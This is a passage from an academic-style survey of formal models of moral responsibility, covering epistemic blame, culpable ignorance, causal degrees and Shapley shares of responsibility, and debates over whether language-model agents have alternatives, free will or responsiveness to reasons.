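| **Parents take her away in November** | dies | lives |

The parents could not tell the columns apart, so they did not know how to save her. The university could. In such cases one coalition, *C*, has the knowledge and another, *D*, has the power to act:

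```
(α, δ, ω) ⊩ B(C, D, p)   if and only if

  1.  (α, δ, ω) ⊩ p, and
  2.  D has a joint action s such that p is false in every
      play (α', δ', ω') where D does s and where C cannot
      tell the initial state α' apart from α
```

The formula means that *p* happened and *C* knew how *D* could have prevented it. Here *C* is the university, *D* is the parents and *p* is Tatiana's death. If *C* and *D* are the same, the formula expresses ordinary blame. This applies to Poddar, who knew how he could have prevented the death.

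The formula identifies who was in a position to give a useful warning, but not who failed to give one. It would still be true if the university had told the parents everything and been ignored. It would also be true of a stranger who knew the date but had no means of reaching the parents. The formula is narrower than the law in one respect, because in 1976 the California Supreme Court imposed a duty to protect the intended victim not only on therapists who determine that a patient is seriously dangerous, but also on those who "should determine" it by the standards of the profession.

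### Not knowing that there is a danger

A person may know how to prevent a harm without suspecting that there is one to prevent. *Ignorance as an excuse, formally* (Kubyshkina, Pereira and Petrolo, 2025) uses two stories from the philosopher Rik Peels. In one, a father gives his daughter a piece of chocolate that a maniac has secretly poisoned, and he has no reason to suspect anything. In the other, he has heard on the news that somebody is poisoning chocolate in the neighbourhood and notices that the bar is open, but gives it to her anyway. Peels excuses him completely in the first story and only partly in the second.

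Under the know-how definition, the father is blamable in both cases. Keeping the chocolate from his daughter would have protected her whether or not it was poisoned, so he knew an action that would prevent the poisoning. The man who starts a treadmill by pressing what he takes to be a light switch is blamable for the same reason. The definition excuses people who do not know how to avoid a harm, but not people who could not foresee it.

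Kubyshkina and colleagues offer a logic that distinguishes between the two fathers. An agent is excusably ignorant of a truth if it does not hold in any other situation the agent considers. The unsuspecting father considers no situation in which the chocolate is poisoned. Once he hears the news, he does consider one, so his ignorance is no longer excusable.

Another approach compares what an agent did with what it ought to have done. *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts (full paper with proofs)* (2019) gives the example of a doctor who ought to stop a patient's bleeding but should be excused if she does not know how. In *A Logic-Based Analysis of Responsibility*, Ramírez Abarca (2023) defines an objective ought by the best actions in the actual circumstances, and a subjective ought by the best actions across all the situations that the agent cannot tell apart. The father objectively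 ought to have kept the chocolate, but he had no subjective obligation to keep it. A treat is better than no treat if the chocolate is clean and much worse if it is poisoned, so neither option is better in both situations. This is true in both stories, even though the news makes poison more likely, because this logic does not represent likelihood.

### Choosing not to find out

The know-how definition is too lenient towards people who keep themselves ignorant. Suppose the driver at the junction owns a receiver that would have shown her the truck's speed, but she switched it off that morning because she disliked the alerts. She does not know which action is safe, so she is not responsible under the one-shot definition, just like a driver who never had a receiver.

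Philosophers commonly handle such cases by tracing responsibility back to an earlier choice, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* calls the resulting responsibility *derivative*. Several formal systems can do the same if the model includes the earlier choice. Naumov and Tao check every point on the path. In the morning, the driver knew how to avoid a collision whether the truck was slow or fast, by leaving the receiver on and doing what its reading required, so she is epistemically responsible. Gladyshev and colleagues can express the same idea in a formula with two nested steps, meaning roughly that the agent knew of an action after which it would know how to prevent the harm.

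This repair works only if finding out would have guaranteed safety. If the truck might have been going at the medium speed, or if the receiver sometimes fails, the driver had no sure way to avoid the collision even in the morning, so she is excused again.

It also makes people responsible when they had no reason to investigate. Suppose we add to the Tarasoff game a private detective who would certainly have discovered Poddar's plan and its date. The parents could then have hired him and acted on his report, so they count as responsible for their daughter's death, although they had no grounds for suspicion. Agents in these models know the whole game tree, including what every inquiry would lead to. The driver and the parents therefore get the same verdict, and we would need a rule about which inquiries a person ought to make to distinguish them.

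Philosophers disagree about what that rule should be, and *Ethics of ignorance* (Wieland, 2020) describes two rival views. *Volitionism* holds that people are culpable for their ignorance only if they were aware that they had to inform themselves better. *Attributionism* holds that they are culpable whenever their ignorance is due to a lack of moral concern. Volitionism excuses the parents, and it blames the driver only if she realised that she ought to leave the receiver on. Attributionism may blame her even if that never occurred to her, provided that was because she did not care about other people's safety.

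A person can be culpably ignorant without having chosen to remain so, like a driver who meant to switch the receiver on but forgot. *A capacitarian account of culpable ignorance* argues that tracing culpable ignorance back to a choice relies on too narrow an idea of control, and proposes an account based on the person's capacities instead. The formal systems above can represent forgetting by making two situations indistinguishable to the agent, but they can't represent whether she had the capacity to remember.

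## Degrees of responsibility in causal and probabilistic models

The logics of blame described so far classify an agent only as responsible or not responsible. But people often think that one contributor is more to blame than another, or that each member of a large crowd is only slightly to blame. Several researchers have therefore tried to quantify responsibility, mostly using causal models.

### Structural causal models

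A *structural causal model* describes a situation with variables and equations. In a model of an election where eleven people choose between Mr B and Mr G, the variable *X₁* is 1 if the first voter chooses Mr B and 0 if she chooses Mr G, and *X₂* to *X₁₁* record the other votes in the same way. *O* is 1 if Mr B wins. The model's only equation sets *O* to 1 if at least six of the variables *X₁* to *X₁₁* are 1, and to 0 otherwise.

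To find out what would have happened if the first voter had chosen Mr G, we set *X₁* to 0, keep the other votes the same and recompute *O*. Researchers call setting a variable in this way an *intervention*. If *X₁* had an equation, the intervention would override it and leave the other equations unchanged. Someone has to supply the equations, which is easy for an election and much harder for a failure in a deployed AI agent.

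If Mr B wins 6–5, each of his voters passes the but-for test, because he would have lost without her vote. If he wins 11–0, none of them does. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, deal with this by counting how far each voter was from being decisive. Let *k* be the smallest number of other changes after which

- the outcome still happens if the agent acts as she did, and
- it does not happen if she acts otherwise.

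Her *degree of responsibility* is then 1/(*k* + 1), or 0 if no set of changes makes her decisive. In the 6–5 election, *k* is 0, so each of Mr B's voters has degree 1. In the 11–0 election, five others must switch before one voter becomes decisive, so each has degree 1/6. People who voted for Mr G have degree 0 for Mr B's victory.

The measure also gives sensible results in cases that were awkward for the game logics. If three factories pollute a river and pollution from any two would have been enough to kill the fish, each factory has degree of responsibility 1/2. If the clemency board and the governor both refuse to spare the prisoner, each has degree 1/2 for his death, but if only the governor refuses, the governor has degree 1.

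The full definition has a further clause for cases in which one cause preempts another. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. If the model has variables only for the throws, each child has degree 1/2. If we add variables for whose rock hits the bottle, and Billy's hits only if he throws and Suzy's does not hit, Billy's degree is 0. Suzy's degree is 1 if we may consider a situation in which she does not throw and Billy misses, even though he never misses, and 1/2 if we may not. The degrees therefore depend on modelling choices that are unrelated to what the children did.

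Chockler and Halpern admit that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name than "degree of responsibility". The only voter in a 1–0 election has degree 1, and so does each of the 100 voters on the winning side of a 100–99 election, who might reasonably feel less responsible. If one person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on a porch that can hold only 999, another dumps 100, and the porch collapses, their measure gives both people the same degree.

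### Others held fixed, or free to vary

Under the guaranteed-prevention test of the game logics, no individual voter is responsible in either election. A single vote for Mr G cannot ensure that Mr B loses, since the other ten people might all choose Mr B. It takes six voters to ensure it, and any six can, even five who voted for Mr G and one who did not.

The two approaches give different results because they treat the other voters differently. Chockler and Halpern keep the other ten votes as they were, or change as few as possible. In the game logics, responsibility depends on what the agent could have guaranteed however the other ten voted.

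It makes little difference whether the model is written as equations or as a game. In *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021) define causal and strategic responsibility for game trees. For causal responsibility, they hold everyone else's strategy fixed, as Karimian and colleagues do. For strategic responsibility, the coalition must have known at some point on the path how to guarantee a different outcome. In both cases, the coalition must have no unnecessary members. They prove that if we turn a causal model into a game with one player for each variable, the causally responsible coalitions are exactly the but-for causes.

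### Beliefs and costs

The degree of responsibility does not depend on what the agent believed. Chockler and Halpern account for beliefs with a separate *degree of blame*, the average degree of responsibility over the situations the agent considered possible, weighted by the probability the agent gave each one. Suppose ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, knowing that only one rifle has a live bullet but not which one. The marksman with the live bullet has degree of responsibility 1, and the others have 0. If each thinks the bullet is equally likely to be in any rifle, all ten have degree of blame 1/10.

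Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, compare what the agent did with each alternative, and take into account what the alternative would have cost:

```
blame for doing a rather than a'  =  D × (N − E) / N

D = P(outcome if a) − P(outcome if a'),  or 0 if negative
E = cost of a' − cost of a,              or 0 if negative
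```

The agent's *degree of blameworthiness* is the highest value of this formula across all alternatives *a'*. *N* is a number larger than the cost of any available action. The larger *N* is, the less the cost matters.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give an example in which six people will die if an agent does nothing. If the agent pulls a lever, five will still die, but the sixth will die with a probability of only 0.2. An agent who does nothing is not to blame for the five deaths. If pulling the lever has no cost, the agent's degree of blame for the sixth is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Suppose instead that pulling it has a cost to the agent of 30 units, perhaps because of an injury. With *N* = 100, the blame falls to 0.8 × 70/100 = 0.56. With *N* = 40, it falls to 0.8 × 10/40 = 0.2. They leave the choice of *N* to whoever makes the judgement, so two people who agree on all the facts can reach very different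 figures.

In a probabilistic model, the grandfather who left his gun out is to blame even if hiding it might not have worked. Suppose the girl's risk of death is 5% with the gun on the table and 0.1% with the gun hidden. Ignoring costs, the grandfather's blame is the difference, 0.049. This is no longer zero, but it seems far too low for someone whose carelessness has killed a child. The formula measures how much risk he added, but people judge carelessness partly by how easy it would have been to avoid.

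The formula also requires a decision about whose probabilities to use. A drunk driver may sincerely believe he is unlikely to hit anyone, and a doctor may not have read a drug's warning. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would use the probabilities these people should have had. This allows for culpable ignorance, but the formula does not determine what a person should have known.

Taking beliefs into account changes how we assess blame in Frankfurt's cases. In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's version, Jones poisons Smith, but if he had not, Black would have persuaded him to shoot Smith. Jones knows nothing about Black, so he believes Smith would have lived without the poison, and his blame is high. If we instead use probabilities on which Black was certain to succeed, Jones's blame is 0, even though he intended to kill Smith. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept this result and compare it to voting for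 a candidate whom the army would certainly have installed anyway, but most people will find it easier to excuse a vote than a poisoning.

A similar difficulty arises in groups. If every fisherman is sure that the others will overfish, none of them expects his own restraint to save the stock, so each has almost no blame for its collapse. But if the fishermen are treated as a single agent, their blame is close to 1, because together they could have prevented the collapse. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner leave open how to divide the group's blame among its members.

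They treat intention separately from blame. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if they would have acted differently had their act been unable to affect it. For example, Louis plants a bomb at a table where his cousin Rufus will have lunch with Sibella. Rufus stands in the way of an inheritance Louis wants, but Louis has nothing against Sibella. He would have planted the bomb even if it could not hurt her, but not if it could not hurt Rufus. He therefore intends only Rufus's death, though he can be to blame for both deaths.

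### How much sacrifice to demand

Costs can also enter the game logic directly. *The Limits of Morality in Strategic Games* (Cao and Naumov, 2019) begins with a case from the Chinese city of Foshan, where a van ran over a two-year-old girl nicknamed Little Yueyue in 2011. Eighteen people walked past before a stranger moved her to the side of the road and alerted her mother. She later died. People who defended passers-by in such cases pointed to the risk of helping. After a man in Nanjing took an injured woman to hospital in 2006, a court ordered him to pay 40% of her medical costs.

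Cao and Naumov attach a cost to every action and define a coalition as blamable *at sacrifice s* if the outcome happened and the coalition could have ensured that it didn't, at a total cost of at most *s*. Their simplified model has three passers-by, and helping costs ¥1,000. Either of the first two could have saved the girl, so each is blamable at a sacrifice of ¥1,000 or more. The third arrived too late and is not blamable at any sacrifice. Someone who thinks strangers owe each other at most ¥500 would blame none of the three individually.

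Under the original definition, Keyne is blamable for losing his wallet to the mugger. With the limit, he is blamable only if we set it high enough to include his life.

Cao and Naumov count the full cost of preventing the harm, whereas Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner count only how much more prevention would have cost than what the agent did. Suppose one passer-by was on his way to spend ¥1,000 on a wheelchair for his ill child. Putting that money towards the girl's medical bill instead would have cost him nothing extra, but his child would have had to go without the wheelchair. Here the full cost seems the better measure. When a company spends too little on safety, the extra cost is more informative, because it shows how little more the company would have had to spend.

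### Three conditions for individual responsibility

The definition behind Braham and van Hees's results on voids and fragmentation dates from 2012. In full, it has three conditions:

- **Agency.** The person can plan, act intentionally and tell the possible outcomes apart.
- **Causal contribution.** The person's conduct passes the NESS test.
- **Avoidance opportunity.** As far as the person could tell, an alternative was less likely to contribute.

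Suppose two snipers fire at the same moment and both bullets pierce the victim's heart. Neither sniper could have saved the victim, so neither is responsible for the death under the version of PAP for consequences. But each could have avoided contributing to the death by not firing, so both meet Braham and van Hees's third condition. That condition is weaker than PAP for consequences because it requires only that the person could have avoided contributing.

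Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, adopts this general approach. He assumes that an AI system has control over any action that results from the correct operation of its program, which satisfies the first condition, and he revises the other two.

Beckers's revision of the causal condition matters when one sniper is slightly faster. The first bullet kills the victim, who collapses, and the second passes overhead. Braham and van Hees represent only the snipers' strategies, so their model is the same for this case as for the one in which both bullets hit. Beckers adds variables for the bullets, and the slower sniper is then neither a cause of the death nor responsible for it. Baier and colleagues defend the opposite verdict about two assassins, because physics, not anyone's decision, determines which bullet arrives first. A court can convict the slower sniper of attempted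 murder, which seems to describe what he did better than either full responsibility for the death or none.

Beckers also adds a counterfactual requirement to the NESS test. If the faster sniper had not fired, the victim would have stayed on his feet and the second bullet would have killed him. Tracing the causes link by link would then make the faster sniper's failure to fire a cause of the death. Beckers excludes such cases by requiring that some other choice would not have caused the outcome along the same route or part of it. The alternative here, firing, fails this requirement because it would also have killed the victim, by a more direct route.

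For the third condition, Beckers compares two probabilities, both based on the agent's beliefs before acting. An agent who caused an outcome is responsible for it if there was an alternative that

1. made the outcome less likely, or
2. left the outcome equally likely, but made it less likely that the agent would cause it.

He defends this order of priority with the example of a bomb that explodes if at least one of two switches is on. The signal passes through different detonators depending on which switches are on. An assassin controls the second switch and thinks there is a 60% chance that his partner will turn on the first. The assassin turns on his switch, his partner does nothing, and the bomb explodes.

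| The assassin's choice | Chance of an explosion | Chance that his choice causes one |
|---|---|---|
| switch on | 1 | 0.4 |
| switch off | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The second column of figures looks odd because of the wiring. If the partner's switch is on, the assassin activates an extra detonator by leaving his own switch off, so leaving it off counts as one of the causes of the explosion. Turning it on therefore *minimises* his chance of causing an explosion, and the third of Braham and van Hees's conditions excuses him. Beckers holds him responsible because he raised the chance of an explosion from 0.6 to 1.

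Beckers's verdict is clearly right, but the case is less damaging to Braham and van Hees than it looks. Their models connect choices directly to outcomes, without intermediate steps such as detonators. In such a model, turning the switch on is always a cause of the explosion and leaving it off never is, so Braham and van Hees would also blame the assassin. The case counts against their third condition only if we combine that condition with a more detailed account of causes, which Beckers thinks they need anyway.

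Beckers's second clause covers people who think they make no difference. For example, each of ten soldiers in a firing squad might have a live round and be certain that the other nine will shoot. Refusing would not make the prisoner's death any less likely, so under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula none of them has any blame. Beckers finds that unacceptable. Under his definition all ten are responsible, because each could have avoided being a cause of the death without making it more likely.

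Beckers also defines a degree of responsibility, which adds the increase in the probability of the outcome to a weighted increase in the probability of causing it. Suppose two assassins both shoot and hit, though one is known to be reliable and the other almost always loses his nerve. The reliable one expects to shoot alone, so he thinks the victim's life depends on him, while the nervous one expects the victim to die anyway. Beckers's measure makes the reliable assassin more responsible, and he cites experiments by Kirfel and Lagnado in which people judged similar cases this way.

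### Dividing responsibility into shares

Chockler and Halpern's degrees of responsibility do not add up to a fixed total. In the 6–5 election, six people each have degree 1. Baier and colleagues instead divide responsibility into shares using the *Shapley value*, which the American mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation.

To calculate the shares, we add agents to a coalition one at a time until it is large enough to have avoided the outcome, and we note the agent who completes it. An agent's share is the fraction of all possible orders in which that agent completes the coalition.

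Baier and colleagues apply this to a car accident with three victims. Four bystanders arrive one after another, and each can save one victim. Bystander 1 helps and the others do not, so somebody dies. If everyone else's strategy stays fixed, any two of the other three could have saved the remaining victims. In a second version, bystander 4 would have helped if bystander 3 had. Bystander 3 could then have saved everybody by setting an example, and so could bystanders 2 and 4 together. Bystander 1 never completes the coalition, which leaves six orders to check:

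| Order of joining | Who completes it if nobody copies | Who completes it if 4 would copy 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 2, 4, 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 3, 2, 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 3, 4, 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 4, 2, 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4, 3, 2 | 3 | 3 |

In the first version, bystanders 2, 3 and 4 each have a share of 1/3. In the second, bystander 3 has 2/3 and the other two have 1/6 each. These shares make sense as a measure of influence but are stranger as a measure of blame. Bystander 4 stands by in both versions, and her share halves in the second only because she would have followed a better example if someone had set one.

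The same calculation gives these results for an election with eleven voters:

| Result | Degree of each winning voter | Causal share of each winning voter |
|---|---|---|
| 6–5 | 1 | 1/6 |
| 7–4 | 1/2 | 1/7 |
| 11–0 | 1/6 | 1/11 |

Shares also distinguish the sole voter in a 1–0 election, who has full responsibility, from the voters on the winning side of a 100–99 election, who have 1/100 each. They do not help in the porch case, where each person gets half because either could have prevented the collapse.

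Under strategic rather than causal responsibility, every voter in a secret ballot has a share of 1/11, including those who voted for the loser, because any six voters could have guaranteed a different result and the calculation leaves out how they actually voted. That may fairly describe how power is distributed among the voters, but Mr G's supporters could justly object to sharing responsibility for Mr B's victory.

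A small share of responsibility does not necessarily excuse an agent. Chockler and Halpern point out that in American tort law a wrongdoer's responsibility does not shrink just because someone else also caused the injury. If Suzy and Billy jointly break a $100 bottle and Billy has no money, the owner may be able to recover the full amount from Suzy. Baier and colleagues intend their shares only for comparing agents within one case, so a voter with a share of 1/6 in one election did not necessarily do something worse than a voter with a share of 1/11 in another.

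### Shares of a risk

In the elections and the car accident, the outcome is definite once everyone has chosen. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) extends the Shapley method to cases in which chance also plays a part. Two self-driving cars approach an icy junction and will crash unless at least one of them stops. If it braked, car 1 would fail to stop with probability 0.2 and car 2 with probability 0.6, but neither car brakes.

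For each group of cars, Mu and Najib keep that group's behaviour as it was and let the remaining cars do their best to avoid a crash:

| Cars whose behaviour stays fixed | Lowest possible chance of a crash |
|---|---|
| neither | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 |
| car 1 | 0.6 |
| car 2 | 0.2 |
| both | 1 |

Adding car 1 to the group raises the risk by 0.48 if it joins first and by 0.8 if it joins second. The average, 0.64, is its degree of responsibility. For car 2 the increases are 0.08 and 0.4, which average 0.24. Car 1 bears more responsibility because it had the better chance of stopping. The two degrees add up to 0.88. Nobody is responsible for the other 0.12, since that much risk would have remained even with perfect behaviour.

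Mu and Najib present this as an application of PAP, but it is also close to a probabilistic version of *seeing to it*. Car 1's figure of 0.6 is the crash risk it guarantees by failing to brake, however well car 2 behaves.

Mu and Najib then consider agents that each maximise their expected reward minus λ times their degree of responsibility for the bad outcome, where the designer chooses the number λ. They look for *Nash equilibria*, combinations of strategies in which no agent could do better by changing only its own strategy.

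Suppose each car's only reward is 3 points for the time it saves by not braking, and λ is 10. A car that brakes has no responsibility. If car 1 does not brake, its degree of responsibility is 0.48 or 0.64, depending on what car 2 does, so it loses 4.8 or 6.4 points and does better by braking. If car 2 does not brake, its degree is only 0.08 or 0.24, so it loses at most 2.4 points, which is less than the 3 it gains, and it does better by not braking.

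In the only equilibrium, car 1 brakes and car 2 does not, and the chance of a crash is 0.2. A crash would be certain if both cars were optimized only for time, and the chance would fall to 0.12 if both braked. Car 2 does not brake because its braking would add little to safety. It would brake as well only if the designer raised λ above 37.5.

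## Whether AI systems have alternatives in the sense responsibility requires

In Mu and Najib's model, a car bears part of the responsibility for a crash as long as it had a second action and some chance of preventing the crash. A thermostat can meet a similar standard. Suppose the pipes in an empty house will burst on a freezing night unless the heating comes on. If we list "heating on" and "heating off" as the thermostat's actions and it leaves the heating off, it is counterfactually responsible for the burst pipes, because it had an action that would have prevented them. Yet we would blame the person who set the thermostat badly or ignored a fault, not the thermostat itself.

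The formal models take an agent's options as given, and Beckers assumes that an AI system controls its actions. Anyone who wants to blame an AI system under PAP must still show that its options are real and that it is the kind of thing that can deserve blame. Recent work on both points mostly concerns language models.

### What a language model could have produced

A language model writes one *token*, a word or part of a word, at a time. It computes a score for every possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities. A program called a decoder then picks one token. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) uses the example of a customer-support agent, a language model with access to tools, handling a refund dispute. In a simplified version, the agent has four possible next steps. The probability of a step with score *z* is proportional to exp(*z*/*T*), where *T* is the *temperature*,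 a setting that whoever runs the model can change.

| Next step | Score | *T* = 0.5 | *T* = 1 | *T* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| look up the order | 2.5 | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| pass the case to a human | 1.35 | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| ask for clarification | 1.0 | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| deny the request | −1.0 | 0.0008 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

To choose a step, the decoder draws a number between 0 and 1. At *T* = 1, a number below 0.637 makes the agent look up the order, and a number above 0.981 makes it deny the request. An algorithm computes the whole sequence of numbers from a starting value called the *seed*, so the numbers only look random.

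Suppose the draw is 0.99 and the agent denies a valid claim. Whether the agent could have done otherwise depends on which facts we hold fixed, as it did with Keyne and the mugger.

If we fix a model's weights (the numbers set by training), the prompt, the seed and the exact conditions of the computation, only one output is possible. Those conditions are difficult to fix in practice. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab asked a model 1,000 times to "Tell me about Richard Feynman", at a temperature of 0, where the decoder always takes the most probable token. It got 80 different answers, which were all identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The answers differed because the load on the server varied. The load affects how many requests the server processes together,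 which can change the order in which it adds numbers and therefore how it rounds them. When the company used software that removes this effect, all 1,000 answers were identical.

So a model in exactly the same circumstances would always have produced the same output. But if determinism is true, the same goes for Kurt, and anyone who excuses the model for this reason has to excuse him too.

If the seed varies, the agent sometimes looks up the order and sometimes denies the request. The weights and the prompt therefore leave both actions open, but a coin toss also leaves two outcomes open, and the agent has no influence over the random draw. An operator can also remove the alternatives by setting the temperature to 0, which doesn't change any of the model's token scores. It would be odd if that setting decided whether the agent could deserve blame. Repeated runs are still informative because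 they indicate how much an output depends on the model and the prompt, and how much on the draw. A denial that occurs in 2% of runs is weaker evidence about the model than one that occurs in 98%.

We can also keep the weights and seed fixed and change the reasons the agent is given. Suppose we add a receipt to the prompt that plainly entitles the customer to a refund, and the agent now grants the refund. Then the process behind its choice responded to a reason. Fischer and Ravizza test Jones's deliberation the same way, and the test works equally well without randomness.

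| Held fixed | Varied | Result | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| weights, prompt, seed, computing conditions | nothing | one output | the run was deterministic |
| weights, prompt | seed | several outputs | the prompt left the choice open, but not that the agent controlled it |
| weights, seed | reasons in the prompt | the output changes or does not | whether the process responds to reasons |

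### List's three conditions

In *Can AI systems have free will?* (2025), List extends his account of agent-level possibility to machines. He holds that anything has free will if and only if it meets three conditions:

- **Intentional agency.** It pursues goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- **Alternative possibilities.** It has more than one course of action to choose from.
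- **Causal control.** Its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

The third condition has two counterfactual parts. Without the intention, the agent would not have acted as it did, and with the same intention in slightly different circumstances, it would still have done so. For the refund agent, we would ask whether its actions vary with something like a goal of settling the dispute, or whether we can explain them only by describing its arithmetic.

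List borrows his method from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who proposed that a system is an agent if we can usefully predict it by treating it as one. List, however, regards successful explanation only as evidence of agency. When we explain why a self-driving car failed to stop, we usually want to know why it drove on instead of stopping. An explanation in terms of goals answers this by assuming that the car had both options and selected one. List argues that if such explanations are the best we have, we have good reason to think that the alternatives are real.

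List does not require indeterminism, because the relevant alternatives exist at the level at which we describe goals and options. The refund agent's seed and rounding errors belong to a lower level, like Kurt's particles. List does not require unpredictability either. He dislikes alcohol and always orders a soft drink at restaurants. His friends could predict the order, but he still chooses it.

The thermostat fails because treating it as a switch explains its behaviour at least as well as treating it as an agent. List says the same of a simple chess computer, which we can describe as a rule that maps each position to a move. He would attribute free will to an AI system only if treating it as an agent explained its behaviour clearly better than the alternatives, for instance because the system was too complex for any other explanation to be practical.

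List's last suggestion is the weakest part of his account. If complexity makes the difference, a system could seem to lose its free will when researchers find better ways to analyse it. List can reply that new research would change our evidence, not the system. But complexity alone should then count for little as evidence, since a weather system is also too complex to follow in detail and has no goals. The better evidence is that describing the system in terms of goals and beliefs captures patterns in its behaviour that a lower-level description would miss.

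List leaves open whether any existing AI system qualifies, and he does not think free will is enough for moral responsibility. Great apes probably meet his three conditions, but they largely lack the capacity for moral thought. *Beyond Personhood* (2024) cautions that a model may represent moral judgements in great detail and still have little control over the matters they concern. A model that drafts advice for a doctor, for example, does not decide which treatment the patient gets.

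### Free will and autonomy

Frank Martela's *Artificial intelligence and free will* (2025) goes further and argues that some language-model agents already meet List's conditions. His two examples are Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, and Spitenik, an imaginary assassin drone. Voyager sets itself goals, breaks them into plans and revises the plans when they fail. Martela argues that we cannot understand or predict either one without assuming that it has goals, faces alternatives and acts on its intentions. He calls this *functional free will* and distinguishes it from *physical free will*, in which intentions would alter physical chains of causes. List rejects the distinction because it suggests that the functional kind is second-rate.

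Martela, too, says that free will is not enough for moral responsibility. But *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, Aalto University's statement about his paper, suggests that responsibility "may move from the AI developer to the AI agent itself".

Two philosophers at Sharif University of Technology in Tehran fear exactly this. In *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they argue that List has confused the free will that responsibility requires with *functional autonomy*, the ability to pursue a goal flexibly without human help. Developers could then escape blame by saying that the system made the decision. They propose three levels:

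1. A functionally autonomous system pursues goals that others have given it.
2. A system with strong free will can also revise its ultimate goals in the light of its values. They think this requires conscious experience and emotions such as guilt.
3. A morally responsible system is also sensitive to norms and can reflect on its reasons.

They place all current AI systems at the first level. Their criticism applies to Martela at least as much as to List, because Martela makes the claim about existing agents.

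The charge of confusion is not quite fair, because both List and Martela explicitly separate free will from responsibility. The demand that an agent be the source of its own goals is also hard to limit to machines, since nobody chooses their first desires and source incompatibilists make the same demand of people. To show that emotions matter, the Sharif philosophers cite surveys in which people attribute free will to robots only if they assume that the robots have feelings. These surveys are evidence of how people use the term "free will", not of what justifies blame.

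Their worry about developers has more substance, but it does not depend on whether AI systems have free will. An employer who gives an employee dangerous instructions is not excused by the employee's free will. Likewise, a developer would need a further argument to show that an AI agent's responsibility reduces the developer's own.

### Whether sampling is choosing

The strongest recent denial that language models can be responsible comes from Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*. His argument, slightly shortened, is this:

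1. Only an agent that can commit itself to what it does can be morally responsible.
2. Commitment requires *intrinsic intentionality* and the ability to treat one's actions as one's own.
3. Language models have neither.
4. So language models cannot be morally responsible.

A state has intentionality if it is *about* something, and its intentionality is intrinsic if the state means something to whoever has it. Someone who wrongly believes there is a dog in the yard is mistaken, but a thermometer that wrongly shows 22°C is only faulty, because its reading is about the temperature only for the people who read it. Keshet thinks a model's outputs are like the thermometer's reading. He adds that variation between runs is not evidence of choice, because drawing a token at random does not involve weighing alternatives or endorsing one.

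He is right about the draw, but the decoder draws a token only after the model has computed the scores. The question is whether any part of that computation amounts to weighing reasons. If random noise in a woman's nerve cells occasionally tipped her decisions, that would not mean that she never chooses.

Keshet's case against the computation rests largely on training. He points out that a model learns to predict the next token of human text, an objective that includes neither truth nor meaning. However, an objective does not determine how a system meets it. List cites Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, who argue that beliefs about the world might be very useful for predicting text, so whether a model has them is largely an empirical matter. Keshet also writes that training does not involve sampling, which is true of the first stage. But developers now also use reinforcement learning,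 in which a model produces sample answers and the training process rewards the good ones. Thinking Machines Lab describes an experiment of this kind on mathematics problems. Rewarding correct answers does not prove that a model grasps meaning, but Keshet's description of how models learn is incomplete without it.

Functionalists hold that a mental state is whatever plays the right causal role, so a machine with the right organisation would have beliefs. Keshet answers that producing the same outputs as a person does not make a model's states meaningful to it. This works against someone who infers understanding from fluent text. But most functionalists also care about the system's internal organisation, and a model might or might not have the right kind. Keshet could insist that no organisation would be enough, but he accepts that intrinsic intentionality may have a physical basis, so he needs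 to explain what a brain has that a model could not have.

Keshet's case against compatibilists is stronger. He agrees with them that free will does not require indeterminism, but argues that models fail even the compatibilist's test because they neither respond to reasons nor regard their outputs as their own. Fischer and Ravizza do require that the process leading to an act be the agent's own, which involves the agent's having come to see itself as a fair target of praise and blame. A model's printing "that was my fault" is weak evidence that it sees itself this way, because it learned from text in which people apologise.

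Keshet gives the example of a model that defends keeping promises in one conversation and breaking them in another. People contradict themselves too, but we can remind them later of what they said. A model that stores nothing between conversations cannot recognise an earlier promise as its own. This limit applies only to some systems, since developers can give an agent a memory. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) describes the American philosopher Robert Brandom's view that commitments are social statuses that exist because people hold each other to what they say. If Brandom is right, whether a system can make commitments depends on whether it can hold others to what they say and be held to what it says, not on whether its states have intrinsic meaning.

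### Whether current models respond to reasons

Keshet's claim that models do not respond to reasons is easier to test than his claim about meaning. An early attempt to test it was Morgan Porter's *Moral Agency in Silico* (2024), which gave language models moral dilemmas at a temperature of 0 and then added complications such as personal relationships and social pressure. Porter reports that the models adjusted their choices, and takes this as evidence that they respond to reasons. But social pressure is not a good reason to change a sound moral judgement, so a good test needs to include both complications that should change the answer and ones that should not.

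Fischer and Ravizza also hold that a responsible agent must recognise reasons in a regular, intelligible pattern but need only act on them some of the time. If agents had to act on them every time, weakness of will would excuse everyone who gives in to it.

Small mismatches between a model's explanations and its choices don't show that it fails that standard. *Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025) compared 14 models on moral dilemmas under ten ethical framings. With the default framing, a model's explanation conflicted with its choice in 8% of cases on average. The models closest to human opinion agreed with the majority of people only 59% of the time, but a model can disagree with the majority and still respond to reasons.

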